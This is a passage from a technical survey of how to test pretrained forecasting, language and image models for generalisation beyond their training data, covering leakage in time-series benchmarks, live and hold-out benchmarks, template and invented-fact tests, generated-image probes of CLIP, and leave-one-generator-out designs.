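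The researchers also compared the models' 80% intervals, the ranges that should contain 80% of outcomes. Averaged over the seven groups, the pretrained models' intervals contained only 71–75% of outcomes, while Theta's contained 89%. A user who needs to plan for bad cases might therefore prefer Theta even where its central forecast is worse.

After their first results, Moghadasi and Ghaderi added one rule, which excluded series with fewer than three distinct values. It removed only a Danish hydropower series that was zero almost throughout. The denominator of that series' MASE was close to zero, and two neural networks had errors of about 60 million and 400 million on it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi relied mainly on ranks, which led to the same conclusion with and without the series.

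### The argument that familiarity remains

The researchers first tried to explain the pattern by measuring how seasonal each group of series was and how irregular its changes were. Weekly Wikipedia views and exchange rates were almost identical on both measures, yet pretrained models gained 28% on one and nothing on the other.

The largest gain was on Wikipedia views, the main source of TimesFM's training data. Testing on data recorded after the model was released ensures that the model was not trained on copies of the test data, but the training and test data still both include Wikipedia views.

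Wikipedia views might also suit all pretrained models. To test this, Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked the six pretrained models on every series and compared the average ranks of the TimesFM and Chronos models. The TimesFM models were 0.53 ranks ahead on the 1,500 Wikipedia series and 0.09 ranks ahead on the 754 others.

Both families forecast the same series, so differences in difficulty between series cancel out. If TimesFM were just the better family, its lead should be about the same in every domain. The remaining difference of 0.44 ranks must come from some match between the model and the domain. The researchers hypothesise that this match is familiarity, which fits the data.

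The effect is small, with a rank-biserial correlation of 0.13 on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means complete separation. If we pick one Wikipedia series and one other series at random, TimesFM's lead will be larger on the Wikipedia series about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The reported p-value, below 0.00001, makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Its calculation assumes that the series are independent, but each group has a single forecast origin, and the same news can affect hundreds of pages at once. The hourly results all come from the 48 hours after midnight on New Year's Day, when electricity use is unusual. Repeating the test from many origins would show how much the ranks vary over time.

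The comparison also mixes domain with frequency. All the Wikipedia series are daily, weekly or monthly, while 725 of the 754 others are hourly. TimesFM may simply be better at slower series, whatever their domain. Testing it on daily and weekly series from other domains would help separate the two explanations.

The monthly results don't fit the familiarity explanation well. Both TimesFM models beat Chronos-2, the newest Chronos model, on daily page views (0.689 and 0.695, against 0.734) and weekly page views (1.073 and 1.089, against 1.106). But all three models scored about the same on monthly page views (0.620 to 0.623), even though TimesFM's training data includes monthly page views too.

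### What the models had trained on

Chronos and TimesFM both trained on Wikipedia views, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe TimesFM as the model with Wikipedia in its corpus. *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026) lists 100,000 daily Wikipedia series in the original Chronos corpus, with an average length of 2,741 values, or about 274 million values in total. *Chronos-2* (2025) also lists 100,000 Wikipedia series, in hourly, daily and weekly versions.

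The difference is therefore in the amount of Wikipedia data. *A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting* (2023), which introduced TimesFM, reports roughly 300 billion Wikipedia values from 2012 to November 2023. The daily series alone contain 115 billion of these values, about 420 times as many as the original Chronos corpus contains. These counts only roughly indicate how much the model learned from each source, because TimesFM's developers drew a fifth of the training examples from synthetic data and divided the rest equally among four frequency groups.

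Weather data show the reverse imbalance:

| Corpus | Wikipedia page views | Weather |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM (2023) | About 300 billion values | 2 million values |
| Chronos (2024) | 274 million values | At least 79 billion values |

The weather figure for Chronos comes from Weatherbench, a dataset derived from ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather that Moghadasi and Ghaderi also used for their test series. The original Chronos model trained on about 84 billion observations, according to *Chronos* (2024), and Weatherbench's hourly series account for most of them. Chronos-2 also trained on Weatherbench.

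If familiarity matters, Chronos should do relatively well on weather. All three Chronos models did have lower average errors there (1.043 to 1.067) than both TimesFM models (1.069 and 1.073). Frequency alone cannot explain this, because both TimesFM models beat two of the three Chronos models on air quality, which is also hourly. Weather is therefore a second domain that supports the researchers' argument, though the differences are at most 3% and come from one two-day period.

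It also means that the 0.09 for the other four domains averages one domain that is well covered in Chronos's training data with three others, so the contrast with 0.53 partly reflects Chronos's training on weather data. The newest TimesFM may have narrowed that gap. Its developers added most of a public collection that, according to *FlowState* (2025), includes about 2.1 billion hourly ERA5 values, but they left out any datasets that overlapped with fev-bench.

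Training on data from a domain does not guarantee an advantage in it either. Both model families had trained on electricity data, but neither beat Theta on the Danish grid data. Much of that training data recorded individual customers' consumption, which may be too different from national load and generation to help.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi also write, incorrectly, that every model they tested on the hold-out came out before 1 January 2026. Google Research's *TimesFM-3*, which announces the newest TimesFM, is dated 31 August 2026, after the test period had ended even for the monthly series. The release date therefore cannot show that TimesFM-3 was not trained on the test data.

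Leakage is still unlikely. Google Research's documentation for the model, *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*, says that the Wikipedia data end in November 2023 and the Google search data end in 2022. It gives no end dates for the public collection or the synthetic and augmented data. The test of this model therefore relies on the developer's description of the corpus, although a temporal hold-out is supposed to make that reliance unnecessary.

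Leaving TimesFM-3 out hardly changes the results. Google published the files for TimesFM 2.5 on its *timesfm-2.5-200m-pytorch* page in September 2025, and Chronos-2 came out in October 2025. TimesFM 2.5 had an error of 1.089 on weekly Wikipedia views, 27% better than the best classical method. The main comparison of ranks would need recalculating, because TimesFM-3 is one of only two models in its family.

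### Scoring forecasts as outcomes arrive

Moghadasi and Ghaderi made their forecasts after the outcomes were known, whereas a live benchmark collects forecasts beforehand. *TS-Arena* (2025) describes a live benchmark platform for electricity data. For a series with a reading every 15 minutes, the platform gives each model the values so far and accepts forecasts only until the next reading. It scores them once the forecast period has passed. It also keeps the original version of every value, so researchers can check what a model was given even if the grid operator later corrects the figures.

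Garza, Rosillo and colleagues (2026), in *Impermanent*, built a live benchmark from activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They count four kinds of event, such as new bug reports and code changes, in 400 popular projects. The models forecast these counts by the hour, day, week and month. In the results up to 12 February 2026, the four pretrained models had the best average ranks:

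| Model | Typical error | Average rank by error | Average rank by forecast distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.609 | 2.98 | 2.04 |
| TiRex | 0.757 | 2.94 | 4.22 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 0.786 | 3.03 | 4.17 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.789 | 3.34 | 4.35 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.272 | 5.39 | 9.50 |
| Dynamic Theta | 1.522 | 5.84 | 6.09 |

The error is relative to a forecast that always predicts zero, so a value above 1 is worse than predicting no activity. The classical methods typically did worse than that, presumably because many projects have long stretches without any events. The last column ranks the models by how well their whole range of predicted outcomes matched what happened. Although the pretrained models were clearly the best of those tested, even TimesFM had a typical score of 1.055 on this measure, slightly worse than always predicting zero.

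TimesFM's lead on GitHub data also affects how to interpret its advantage on Wikipedia. The 2023 paper on TimesFM does not list GitHub activity among the model's training sources. GitHub events and Wikipedia page views both count what people do online, and both can jump suddenly. TimesFM may have learned about such series from Wikipedia and applied that to GitHub, or its design may suit them whatever it trained on. In the second case, some of its advantage on Wikipedia would not come from having trained on Wikipedia data.

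These results are early. The hourly forecasts began on 8 February, so they cover only a few days. The monthly forecasts start from 1 October 2025, before Chronos-2 was public, so at least its first monthly forecast was probably made retrospectively. Later results will not have this problem, and Garza and colleagues expect the rankings to change as more results accumulate.

Models join a live benchmark at different times, so Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LiveHouse-TS*, score each model only on forecasts issued after it joined. Their benchmark has 17 datasets from 11 domains, and they report that its rankings differ greatly from those on older, fixed benchmarks. Leakage in the older benchmarks could be one cause. But the new benchmark also uses different data, and rankings often change with the choice of datasets, so the difference alone doesn't show how much leakage there was. Some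 of the new data also come from familiar sources, including Wikipedia page views.

### A hold-out scored afterwards

A test scored afterwards can produce results as soon as enough new data exist, and it can use the same period for every model. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (Nicolaysen, 2026) tested three pretrained models on forecasting the carbon intensity of electricity, the amount of greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour, over the next 96 hours in nine price zones in Norway and Sweden.

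Two of the models were versions of Timestral, which Mistral AI released on 15 October 2026 without disclosing its training data. The third was Chronos-2. Nicolaysen compared them with two models fitted to each zone's own past data: SARIMA, a classical statistical method, and GBM, which combines many decision trees.

The study had two parts. One used 361 daily forecast origins from 2025, which the models' corpora might have covered. The other used 14 origins from 16 to 29 October 2026, after all the models were public. The table shows by how many percentage points each pretrained model's average percentage error was lower:

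| Model | SARIMA, 2025 | SARIMA, after release | GBM, 2025 | GBM, after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestral-5M | 1.31 | 0.92 | 1.09 | 0.81 |
| Timestral-209M | 1.35 | 1.33 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.17 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

The pretrained models were ahead in all twelve comparisons. All six differences from 2025 were statistically significant, but Nicolaysen reported all six from after the release as "not determined". Before running the pretrained models, he had calculated that with 14 origins he could reliably detect only differences of about 3 points or more, and had decided to draw no conclusions from smaller ones.

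This rule was cautious, since four of the six differences would have passed an ordinary significance test, even after a correction for multiple comparisons. The calculation used the variation in the difference between SARIMA and GBM, and the pretrained models' lead over GBM varied much less. But each forecast covers four days and a new one starts every day, so the 14 forecasts overlap and hold much less information than 14 separate periods would. Following the rule also kept Nicolaysen from choosing the more favourable analysis after seeing the results. By his formula, about 70 daily forecasts would be enough to detect a difference of one point.

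To look for contamination, he subtracted each model's lead after the release from its lead in 2025. A model that had trained on the 2025 data should lose some of its lead on new data. For Timestral-5M against SARIMA, the drop was 1.31 − 0.92 = 0.39 points, the largest of the six drops. None was statistically significant, so the study neither found contamination nor ruled out a moderate amount.

Even a significant drop would have been hard to interpret, because late October 2026 was harder to forecast than 2025 as a whole, as shown by the rise in SARIMA's error from 7.6% to 9.3%. Comparing late October 2026 with the same weeks of 2025 would at least remove the effect of the season. The data also had gaps. In one Norwegian zone, carbon intensity did not change during the new period, so nearly every method had an error of zero there. In another, the procedure had filled in more than half of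 the hourly values, which were missing.

Including a very new model limited the study's hold-out to two weeks. Chronos-2 had been public for about a year, so a hold-out for it alone could have been far longer. Researchers could report both a long test of the older model and a short test that includes every model.

A live benchmark also has an advantage over a test scored afterwards, because researchers who already know the outcomes can choose settings that happen to suit those outcomes, even without meaning to. Nicolaysen limited this risk by fixing his plan and analysis code, with a verifiable timestamp, before running any pretrained model. He has also started a daily log of forecasts made while most of their outcomes are still unknown. The disadvantage of live tests is the wait, which can last months according to *fev-bench*.

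### Dated tests for language models

Test builders can likewise test language models using only questions written after the models' release. Wen and colleagues note that LiveBench and LiveCodeBench do this. Questions about future events are a stricter test, because nobody knows the answers yet. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of language models used as forecasters, compares these live questions with backtests on past events. Backtests are quicker, but the model may have learned the outcome in training, as in the Kodak example earlier. Live questions avoid this problem, but each can be used only until its outcome is known.

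A new question can still closely resemble old ones. Suppose a model is asked in December 2026 whether a central bank will raise interest rates at its next meeting. The answer can't be in the model's training corpus, but the corpus may contain the results of a hundred earlier meetings and many forecasts of them. A model that has learned how often the bank raises rates, and what its officials usually say beforehand, could do well. That skill is useful, but a good score would be weak evidence of how the model would handle an event with no such history.

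A new programming contest problem may likewise have a standard algorithm as its solution, as in many of the CodeForces duplicates described earlier. If the training corpus is open, researchers can also group the new questions by how similar they are to the training data, as Škrinjar and colleagues did with protein structures released after the training cutoff.

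## Generating test data that the corpus does not contain

Even newly recorded data mostly resemble older data, and researchers can't control what they contain. If researchers generate the test data instead, they can choose a factor, or a combination of familiar factors, that is absent from the training data. They can also control how much the test data differ from the training data.

A generated test comes from a simulator, a template or a generative model. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, call synthetic images used in this way a "probe", because researchers can control what changes and see where a model fails. Suppose they want to know whether an image model can recognise a familiar object with an unfamiliar property, such as broccoli made of metal. The procedure has five steps:

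1. Name the one factor to leave out. Here it is the pairing of "metallic" with "broccoli", since the model should know both words separately.
2. Generate items that contain this factor, and keep everything else within the range of the training data.
3. Show that the factor is absent from training, by searching the corpus or, if a program generated the corpus, by inspecting the program.
4. Check that each item is solvable and has the correct label. People should be able to see that the picture shows broccoli and that it looks metallic.
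5. Generate a matching set in the same way with familiar values of the factor, such as green broccoli and metallic spoons.

Without the matching set, a low score on the unfamiliar pairs might only mean that the model handles generated pictures badly. If the model gets 80% of the matching set right and 60% of the unfamiliar pairs, the unfamiliar pairings account for at most 20 percentage points of its errors.

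Many generators draw all their random numbers from a single stream, so adding a sudden jump to a time series can also change the rest of the series, and the versions with and without the jump no longer match. *SynForecast* (Sprangers, Challu and colleagues, 2026) presents a library of 32 time-series generators that avoids this by drawing the underlying series, jumps, anomalies and missing values from separate random streams. Researchers can therefore test a model on exactly the same series with and without a jump.

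### Simulated chaotic systems

A simulator can produce data from equations that no training corpus has used. Zhang and Gilpin (2024), in *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems*, tested the forecasting model Chronos on 135 systems from fields such as neuroscience and astrophysics. A chaotic system follows fixed rules, but small differences in its starting state grow exponentially:

error at time t ≈ (initial error) × e^(t/τ),

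where τ is the system's Lyapunov time. An error of 0.1% therefore grows to 10% in about 4.6 Lyapunov times. Measuring forecasts in Lyapunov times puts fast and slow systems on one scale.

Zhang and Gilpin simulated each system from 20 starting points. Chronos received 512 values, about 17 Lyapunov times, and forecast the next 300, or 10 Lyapunov times. The researchers could easily get the correct values by continuing each simulation. For comparison, they trained five other kinds of model separately on the same 512 values.

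A forecast counted as valid until its percentage error passed 30. By this measure, the three largest versions of Chronos did better than every trained model except N-BEATS, and their forecasts stayed valid for up to about one Lyapunov time. But the trained models had little data to learn from, and some of them can forecast chaos for longer when they have more.

The evidence that the test data were absent from the training corpus was weaker than the test design. Zhang and Gilpin wrote that "as far as we know" nobody had trained a pretrained forecaster on classical chaotic systems. That is plausible for Chronos, whose developers listed their sources. But weather is also chaotic, and weather records make up most of the Chronos corpus, so the model had already trained on irregular oscillations, although data from these particular equations were probably new to it.

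The assumption is also less safe now. In *Mix, Don't Pick*, Nagpal, Sanyal and colleagues (2026) trained forecasting models on the output of eleven generators, one of which simulates chaotic systems. Anyone repeating the 2024 test today has to check each model's training data again.

#### Copying from the context

Zhang and Gilpin noticed that Chronos forecast best when the last 30 values before the forecast resembled an earlier stretch of the context. In a follow-up, Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, turned this observation into a forecasting rule that needs no training:

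1. Take the last D values of the context.
2. Find the earlier stretch of D values that is closest to them.
3. Copy the values that came after that stretch, and repeat them if the forecast has to be longer.

With D = 2 and the context 4, 7, 5, 2, 8, 4, 7, the rule matches the last two values to the earlier pair 4, 7 and forecasts the values that followed that pair, 5, 2, 8. The rule works on chaotic systems because they keep returning close to earlier states and then follow nearly the same course for a while. A longer context usually contains a closer match.

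On the same 135 systems, the rule had lower errors than all six pretrained models: Chronos, Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Time-MoE, Moirai and DynaMix. It also reproduced the systems' long-run behaviour better. DynaMix had higher errors than the rule even though its pretraining data came from chaotic systems. Forecasts from several of the other models drifted towards the average value, which makes long forecasts too flat.

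Chronos could therefore forecast solutions of equations it had not trained on, but this is poor evidence that it had learned how such systems work. Copying also works on new data, and Chronos may have copied less well than the rule does.

Researchers can also use the simulator to make copying fail. Zhang and Gilpin let the systems' behaviour drift over time, so that the past predicted the future less well, and the forecasts steadily worsened as the drift increased. A stricter test would check whether any models still forecast well on drifting systems where the copying rule does badly.

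### Templates and invented facts

For text, the simplest generator is a template with blanks. In "Ana has 12 apples and gives away 5", the blanks might be the name, the fruit and the two numbers, where the second number must be smaller than the first. A program can then compute the answer to any version. With 100 names, 20 fruits, 90 values for the first number and 9 for the second, this template has 1.62 million versions, and a corpus is unlikely to contain more than a few of them.

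The best-known early example is *GSM-Symbolic* by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024). They turned 100 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset into templates and generated 50 versions of each. The tested models' accuracy fell when only the numbers changed, and fell by up to 65% when the researchers added a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. Current models are far better at mathematics than those tested, so the study is now mainly useful for its design.

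A template removes exact copies, but if the original problem is in the corpus, every new version is still a semantic duplicate of it. A sharp drop in accuracy is good evidence that a model depended on the original's wording or numbers, as Schaeffer's small models did when they failed almost every altered problem. If accuracy doesn't drop, the model can apply the method to new numbers, but it may still have learned the method from the original. The irrelevant clause instead tests whether the model recognises that it should ignore part of the problem.

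Questions about invented worlds prevent a model from relying on facts it learned in pretraining. Suppose a model receives three documents, which say that Marie Curie discovered radium, that she was born in Warsaw, and that Warsaw is in Poland. The model is then asked which country the discoverer of radium was born in. In the invented version, Tessa Vorling discovered ostrium, she was born in Calden, and Calden is in Merovia. The three facts connect in the same way in both versions, but a model can answer only the real one from memory.

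*SynthWorlds* (2025) uses two sets of documents with the same structure, one with real names and one with invented names, and parallel tasks for both. Models did better on the tasks with real names. Giving them access to the documents narrowed the gap but did not close it.

If a model scored 85% on the version with real facts and 60% on the version with invented ones, its knowledge of the real facts could account for up to 25 points. Some of the gap might come from the names, because models may process unfamiliar names less reliably. It is easier to show that invented facts are absent from the training data than to show this for real facts. Researchers can search an open corpus for the invented names, and names built from random syllables are unlikely to appear in the same roles in a closed corpus. However, the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of reasoning, because only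 the facts are new and any large corpus contains many texts that link a person to a birthplace and a birthplace to a country.

### New questions written by people

Researchers can also pay people to write new questions that match an old test. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a data-labelling company, did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Their writers produced about 1,200 problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models, and the team matched them to GSM8K in difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little sign of a drop.

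Dekoninck's experiments on GSM8K showed that newly written questions can reveal more score inflation than reworded ones. People writing new questions also vary them in ways a template designer would not think of, which brings the test closer to real use.

The main disadvantages of writing new questions by hand are time and cost. Writers need weeks to produce what a template generates in seconds, and matching the difficulty takes further work. Once the questions are published, they may also enter training data, which is why the GSM1k problems were initially kept private. A template can supply new items for every test, but a developer who has the template can train on its output, and then only the names and numbers in the test are new.

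Writers also cannot easily control how much a new problem differs from those in the corpus, because they don't know what the corpus contains. They can write a problem of the same kind as an old one, but they would need to search the corpus to find out whether the method for solving it is rare or absent there.

### Generated images of unseen combinations

Image generators can draw things that hardly anyone has photographed. Abbasi, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2024), in *Deciphering the Role of Representation Disentanglement*, used one to test whether CLIP models recognise new combinations of a familiar object and a familiar property. They paired 140 adjectives with the names of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and had SD-XL Turbo, a text-to-image model, draw all 140,000 combinations. Three filters followed:

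- People checked that each picture showed both the object and the property.
- A search of the captions in four groups of public datasets (LAION, CommonPool, YFCC and CC) removed every pair whose two words occurred together in any caption, even if the adjective described something else.
- A nearest-neighbour search compared the remaining pictures with the images in those datasets, and people removed pictures that had a close match.

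About 60,000 pictures of more than 20,000 pairs remained. CLIP had to choose the correct pair from about 21,000, so random guessing would succeed less than 0.01% of the time. The published version of the paper, *Investigating Compositional Generalization in CLIP Models*, includes these results:

| Training data | Image encoder | Accuracy on the new pairs | Included in the search? |
|---|---|---|---|
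| LAION | ViT-L/14 | 64.6% | Yes |
| LAION | ViT-B/32 | 61.1% | Yes |
| OpenAI's private data | ViT-L/14 | 52.3% | No |
| OpenAI's private data | ViT-B/32 | 47.1% | No |
| CC | ResNet-50 | 26.6% | Yes |
| YFCC | ResNet-50 | 12.2% | Yes |

The best CLIP models can clearly combine what they know about objects and properties. The caption search was also strict, because it removed many pairs that never described one object. But a caption search cannot rule out that the combination was in the pictures. A photograph of a metal broccoli might have a caption that reads "my new sculpture", says "steel" or is in Japanese. Udandarao's count of captions that share no concept with their pictures suggests that such mismatches are common. The image search should catch some of these cases, but only if its vectors place the matching photograph among the closest results.

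Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the test data was absent from its models' training data. Those models scored lower than the LAION models with the same encoders, so any hidden overlap did not put them ahead.

The test also lacked a set of common pairs, such as green broccoli, from the same image generator, which would have isolated the effect of new combinations. Abbasi and colleagues instead compared the results with accuracy on ImageNet's ordinary photographs, where the model chooses among 1,000 classes rather than 21,000 pairs. The difference between the two scores therefore reflects the longer list of answers and the change from photographs to generated pictures, as well as the new combinations.

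ImageNet includes many obscure animals whose names occur in few captions. Such a name will rarely share a caption with any given adjective, so the caption search is more likely to keep combinations that include it. CLIP may then fail because the object is rare in its training data rather than because the combination is new.

#### Choosing the distance from training

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, corrected for rare words and replaced the division into seen and unseen pairs with a scale. They considered only words that occur in more than 10,000 LAION-400M captions, and scored each pair of words by its pointwise mutual information (PMI):

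PMI(a, b) = log[p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))].

In the usual form of this measure, p(a) is the share of captions that contain the word a, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both a and b. Suppose "teapot" occurs in 1 of every 2,000 captions and "kitchen" in 1 of every 200. If the words were unrelated, about 1,000 of the 400 million captions would contain both. If 10,000 do, the PMI is the natural logarithm of 10, or 2.3. If only 100 do, the PMI is −2.3. A pair can therefore have a low score even when both words are common.

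Qu and Xie chose 200,000 word pairs across the whole range of co-occurrence, including some that never share a caption. In each pair, one word named an ImageNet class and the other an accompanying object. A language model wrote a caption for each pair, and an image generator produced an image from the caption. They then tested whether a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M could identify the class.

Accuracy rose steadily with PMI, and was 14 points higher for the 5% of images with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest. The reported correlation of 0.97 must describe averages over groups of images, since each answer is either right or wrong. It therefore shows that the trend is regular, but doesn't show that PMI accounts for most individual errors. The gap was only slightly smaller for larger models, falling from 14.8 points for the smallest of four models to 13.4 for the largest.

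The image generator might have drawn unusual pairs less clearly, so Qu and Xie ran a second test with real photographs. They pasted a picture of another object, at most a tenth of the photograph's size, onto ImageNet images. Accuracy was still 10 points lower with the least expected objects than with the most expected ones. Fine-tuning CLIP on photographs edited this way cut the gap to 1 point on new edited photographs, but barely changed the pattern on the fully generated images. A developer could therefore do well on one generated test by training on similar items, without fixing the underlying weakness.

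Collected tests rarely contain enough unfamiliar combinations for this kind of analysis. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues examined a benchmark in which a model must choose between a correct caption and one with the properties swapped, such as "a red car and a blue house" and "a blue car and a red house". They looked for the same pairings of property and object in COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs that stood in for the models' later training data. Only 1.2% of the items had no pairing in common with COCO. Overlap was also more common in the correct captions (79.8%) than in the swapped ones (41.8%), so a model could often choose correctly by picking the more familiar caption.

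Peng and colleagues therefore also built a synthetic test with three levels of novelty. All nine CLIP models they tested were most accurate when every pairing was familiar, less accurate when only some were, and least accurate when all were new.

A simpler control can show whether a model recognises the parts of a combination. *Auto-Comp* (2026) tests 20 models on generated images of one, two or three objects. All of them did well with one object but much worse with more. They could therefore recognise the individual colours and objects, but had trouble working out which colour belonged to which object.

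### Leaving out a whole generator

The claim that a training corpus lacks a particular pattern is hardest to dispute when the whole corpus is synthetic. Many forecasting models and models for tables now learn entirely from synthetic data. *Empowering Time Series Analysis with Synthetic Data*, a survey by Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025), lists eight such forecasting models, as well as others, such as Chronos and TimesFM, that learned from a mixture of real and generated series. If a program generated every training example, researchers can leave out one part of the program and know what the model has not been trained on, without searching the corpus for copies. This works only for models trained without real data, because real data may contain the omitted pattern.

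Changing only a generator's random seed produces new series from the same distribution. *DoTime* (2026) reports a test on series made this way, with the same generator settings as the training data. Such a test is a useful check for memorised series, but it is not an out-of-distribution test.

*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) describes a stricter experiment with images. The researchers trained CLIP-style models from scratch on generated scenes of up to two objects. Each object had C properties, each with V possible values, so there were V^C possible objects. For example, three properties (such as colour, shape and size) with four values each give 4³ = 64 objects. The training scenes contained between 10% and 90% of the possible objects, and the test scenes contained only the remaining ones.

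Models trained on few objects could recognise properties but did little better at recognising objects than a baseline that ignores which properties belong together. Models trained on many objects were almost perfect on unseen ones. Part of the reason may be that unseen objects are closer to the training data when coverage is high. In the example with 64 objects, each object has nine neighbours that differ from it in one property. On average, about one of these neighbours is in training at 10% coverage and about eight are at 90%. Testing on unseen objects is therefore much easier at high coverage.

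#### Tests of detectors

Researchers have also tested detectors of AI-made content by leaving whole generators out of the training data. *UniGADD* (2026) holds out a different generator from run to run and tests whether the detector recognises its images as fake. Every detector in the comparison was less accurate on unseen generators than on seen ones. On unseen generators, UniGADD's accuracy was 85.5%, compared with 73.6% for an earlier supervised method and 53.8% for a simple classifier built on DINOv2, a pretrained image model.

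The drop was much smaller for text. *LLMTrace* (2025) reports that a detector's F1 score fell by less than 1.5% when its training data contained no text from the tested family of language models. The researchers removed whole families, such as all Llama models, so that the detector could not learn a family's patterns from the text of a smaller or older model.

Even then, the test data may not be fully separate from the training data. One of the three test models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further, so any Qwen text in the training set would have come from a closely related model. The detector also started from mmBERT, a pretrained language model. The researchers controlled the detector's later training data but not all of mmBERT's pretraining corpus, which included web text and could therefore contain AI-written pages.

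#### A design with eleven forecasting generators

Nagpal and colleagues have most of what they would need for a stricter test in forecasting. They used eleven generators, which fall into roughly six groups:

| Kind of series | Generators |
|---|---|
| Linear statistical models | ARIMA, ETS |
| Random processes, including changing volatility | fBm, SDE, GARCH |
| Deterministic chaos | Chaotic |
| Mixtures of signals, trends and seasons | TimeSynth, TSI |
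| Steps and waves with sharp corners | StepFunction, Waveform |
| Smooth random curves from Gaussian processes | KernelSynth |

Every training corpus contained 1 million series of 1,024 values each. The researchers trained small versions of Chronos and Moirai from scratch on each generator alone and on an equal mixture of all eleven. They then tested the models on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of real series. They suggest leave-one-generator-out experiments as future work to find out how much each generator contributes.

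A test of generalisation to an unseen generator could use the same materials. To leave out chaos, for example, researchers would:

1. Train one model on all eleven generators, with about 91,000 series from each.
2. Train an identical model on the other ten, with 100,000 series from each, so that both corpora have 1 million.
3. Generate new chaotic series and test both models on them.
4. Test both models on new series from the ten shared generators, to check that they are otherwise about equally good.
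5. Repeat this with each of the other generators left out, and with several random starting weights.

The result for a generator g is the ratio

R(g) = (error on g of the model trained without g) / (error on g of the model trained with g).

If the errors are 1.5 and 1.2, R is 1.25, so leaving the generator g out of training raises the error by 25%. A ratio near 1 is harder to interpret, because some random processes are almost unpredictable and both models would do equally badly on them whatever they had learned. The ratio is therefore informative only if the model trained with g clearly beats a simple forecast.

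Researchers also have to leave out related generators together. The simplest ETS model gives the same forecasts as one kind of ARIMA model, so a model trained without ETS may still have learned most of what it needs from ARIMA. Likewise, KernelSynth can still produce repeating patterns when the Waveform generator is left out. Researchers could use this overlap to vary the distance between training and test data, by first leaving out ETS alone and then both ETS and ARIMA.

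The full design needs eleven new training runs for each type of model and each set of starting weights. To use less computation, researchers could start from the models that Nagpal and colleagues trained on single generators and test each one on new series from the other ten. This would fill an 11 × 11 grid without any further training. Researchers should do this for both types of model, because the same generator can be more useful for one than for the other. On GIFT-Eval, ETS was the second-best single generator for Moirai and the worst for Chronos.

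#### What the existing ablations measure

Other forecasting studies have left generators out of the training data but tested the models on real data. Moroshan, Siems and colleagues (2025), in *TempoPFN*, trained a model on ten kinds of synthetic series. According to Sprangers and colleagues, removing the series generated from stochastic differential equations raised the error on GIFT-Eval by about 26%. In their own experiments, Sprangers and colleagues found that removing a family of classical generators raised the error on M4, a collection of real series, by only about 2%. These figures measure how useful each generator is for forecasting real series, not how well a model forecasts series from the missing generator.

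One result from SynForecast comes closer. Models trained on its synthetic series did badly on M4's hourly data, and Sprangers and colleagues found that the training series contained no daily cycles. Adding daily cycles cut both tested models' errors by 43–63%. But the researchers found this gap only after the models had failed, and the real test series also differed from the synthetic training series in other ways.

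The same kind of test would suit models for tables. Türkmen, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Evaluating Data Priors for Tabular Foundation Models*, put several published generators behind one interface and trained the same small model on 250,000 tasks from each. They too tested the models only on real tables. Generators from the same software library tended to produce similar tables, even when they used different mechanisms, so a leave-out test should leave out all the generators from a library together.

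Researchers could then measure how far the left-out tables are from the rest. Zhao, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior*, describe each table by 21 properties, such as the share of missing values and how strongly the columns depend on each other. They draw a ball around each synthetic table, with a radius equal to the distance to its fifth-nearest synthetic neighbour, and count a benchmark table as covered if it falls inside any ball. The generator behind TabICLv2 covered 57.9% of the 38 classification datasets in TabArena, a standard benchmark, while a reconstruction of TabSwift's generator covered none.

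This kind of distance is only a rough guide to performance. Models with better coverage tended to do better, but most of the association disappeared once Zhao and colleagues removed the differences between the models' average coverage. Türkmen and colleagues also found two real-data corpora with similar statistics but different results. A model that learned to predict randomly chosen columns scored an average of 0.844 on real tables, while one that always predicted the original target column scored 0.781 (chance is 0.5). Predicting different columns gave the first model a wider range of tasks to learn from.

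## Checking that a generated test measures generalisation

A generated test can give a misleading score in at least four ways:

| Fault | Usual effect on the score | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The generator and the model learned from the same data | Too high | Compare the generator's training data or formulas with the model's corpus |
| The output looks artificial | Too low, or too high for a model trained on similar output | Test the model on real and generated versions of the same familiar items |
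| The items are unusually hard, easy or ambiguous | Either | Ask people to answer them, and run a control model |
| Developers have trained on the published test | Too high | Compare published items with new ones from the same generator |

### Generators that share the model's training data

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion learn from captioned web images, as CLIP does. If a researcher prompts one for a teapot, it will probably produce a typical web teapot, similar to many that CLIP has trained on. So even though the picture is new, CLIP's success in recognising it is weak evidence of generalisation.

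Image generators and CLIP both tend to do worse on rare concepts, as Udandarao and colleagues found. The generator may draw such a concept wrongly, and CLIP may fail to recognise it. When CLIP mislabels a picture generated to show a wormsnake, someone has to check that the picture does show one.

In forecasting, the model may have trained on the formulas behind the test. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes two such recipes. Chronos's generator, KernelSynth, starts with simple functions called kernels, which describe trends, repeating cycles and smooth local changes. It adds or multiplies randomly chosen kernels to get a combined kernel κ, then draws a whole series at once from a Gaussian process:

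(x₁, …, x_T) ~ N(0, K), where K_ij = κ(t_i, t_j).

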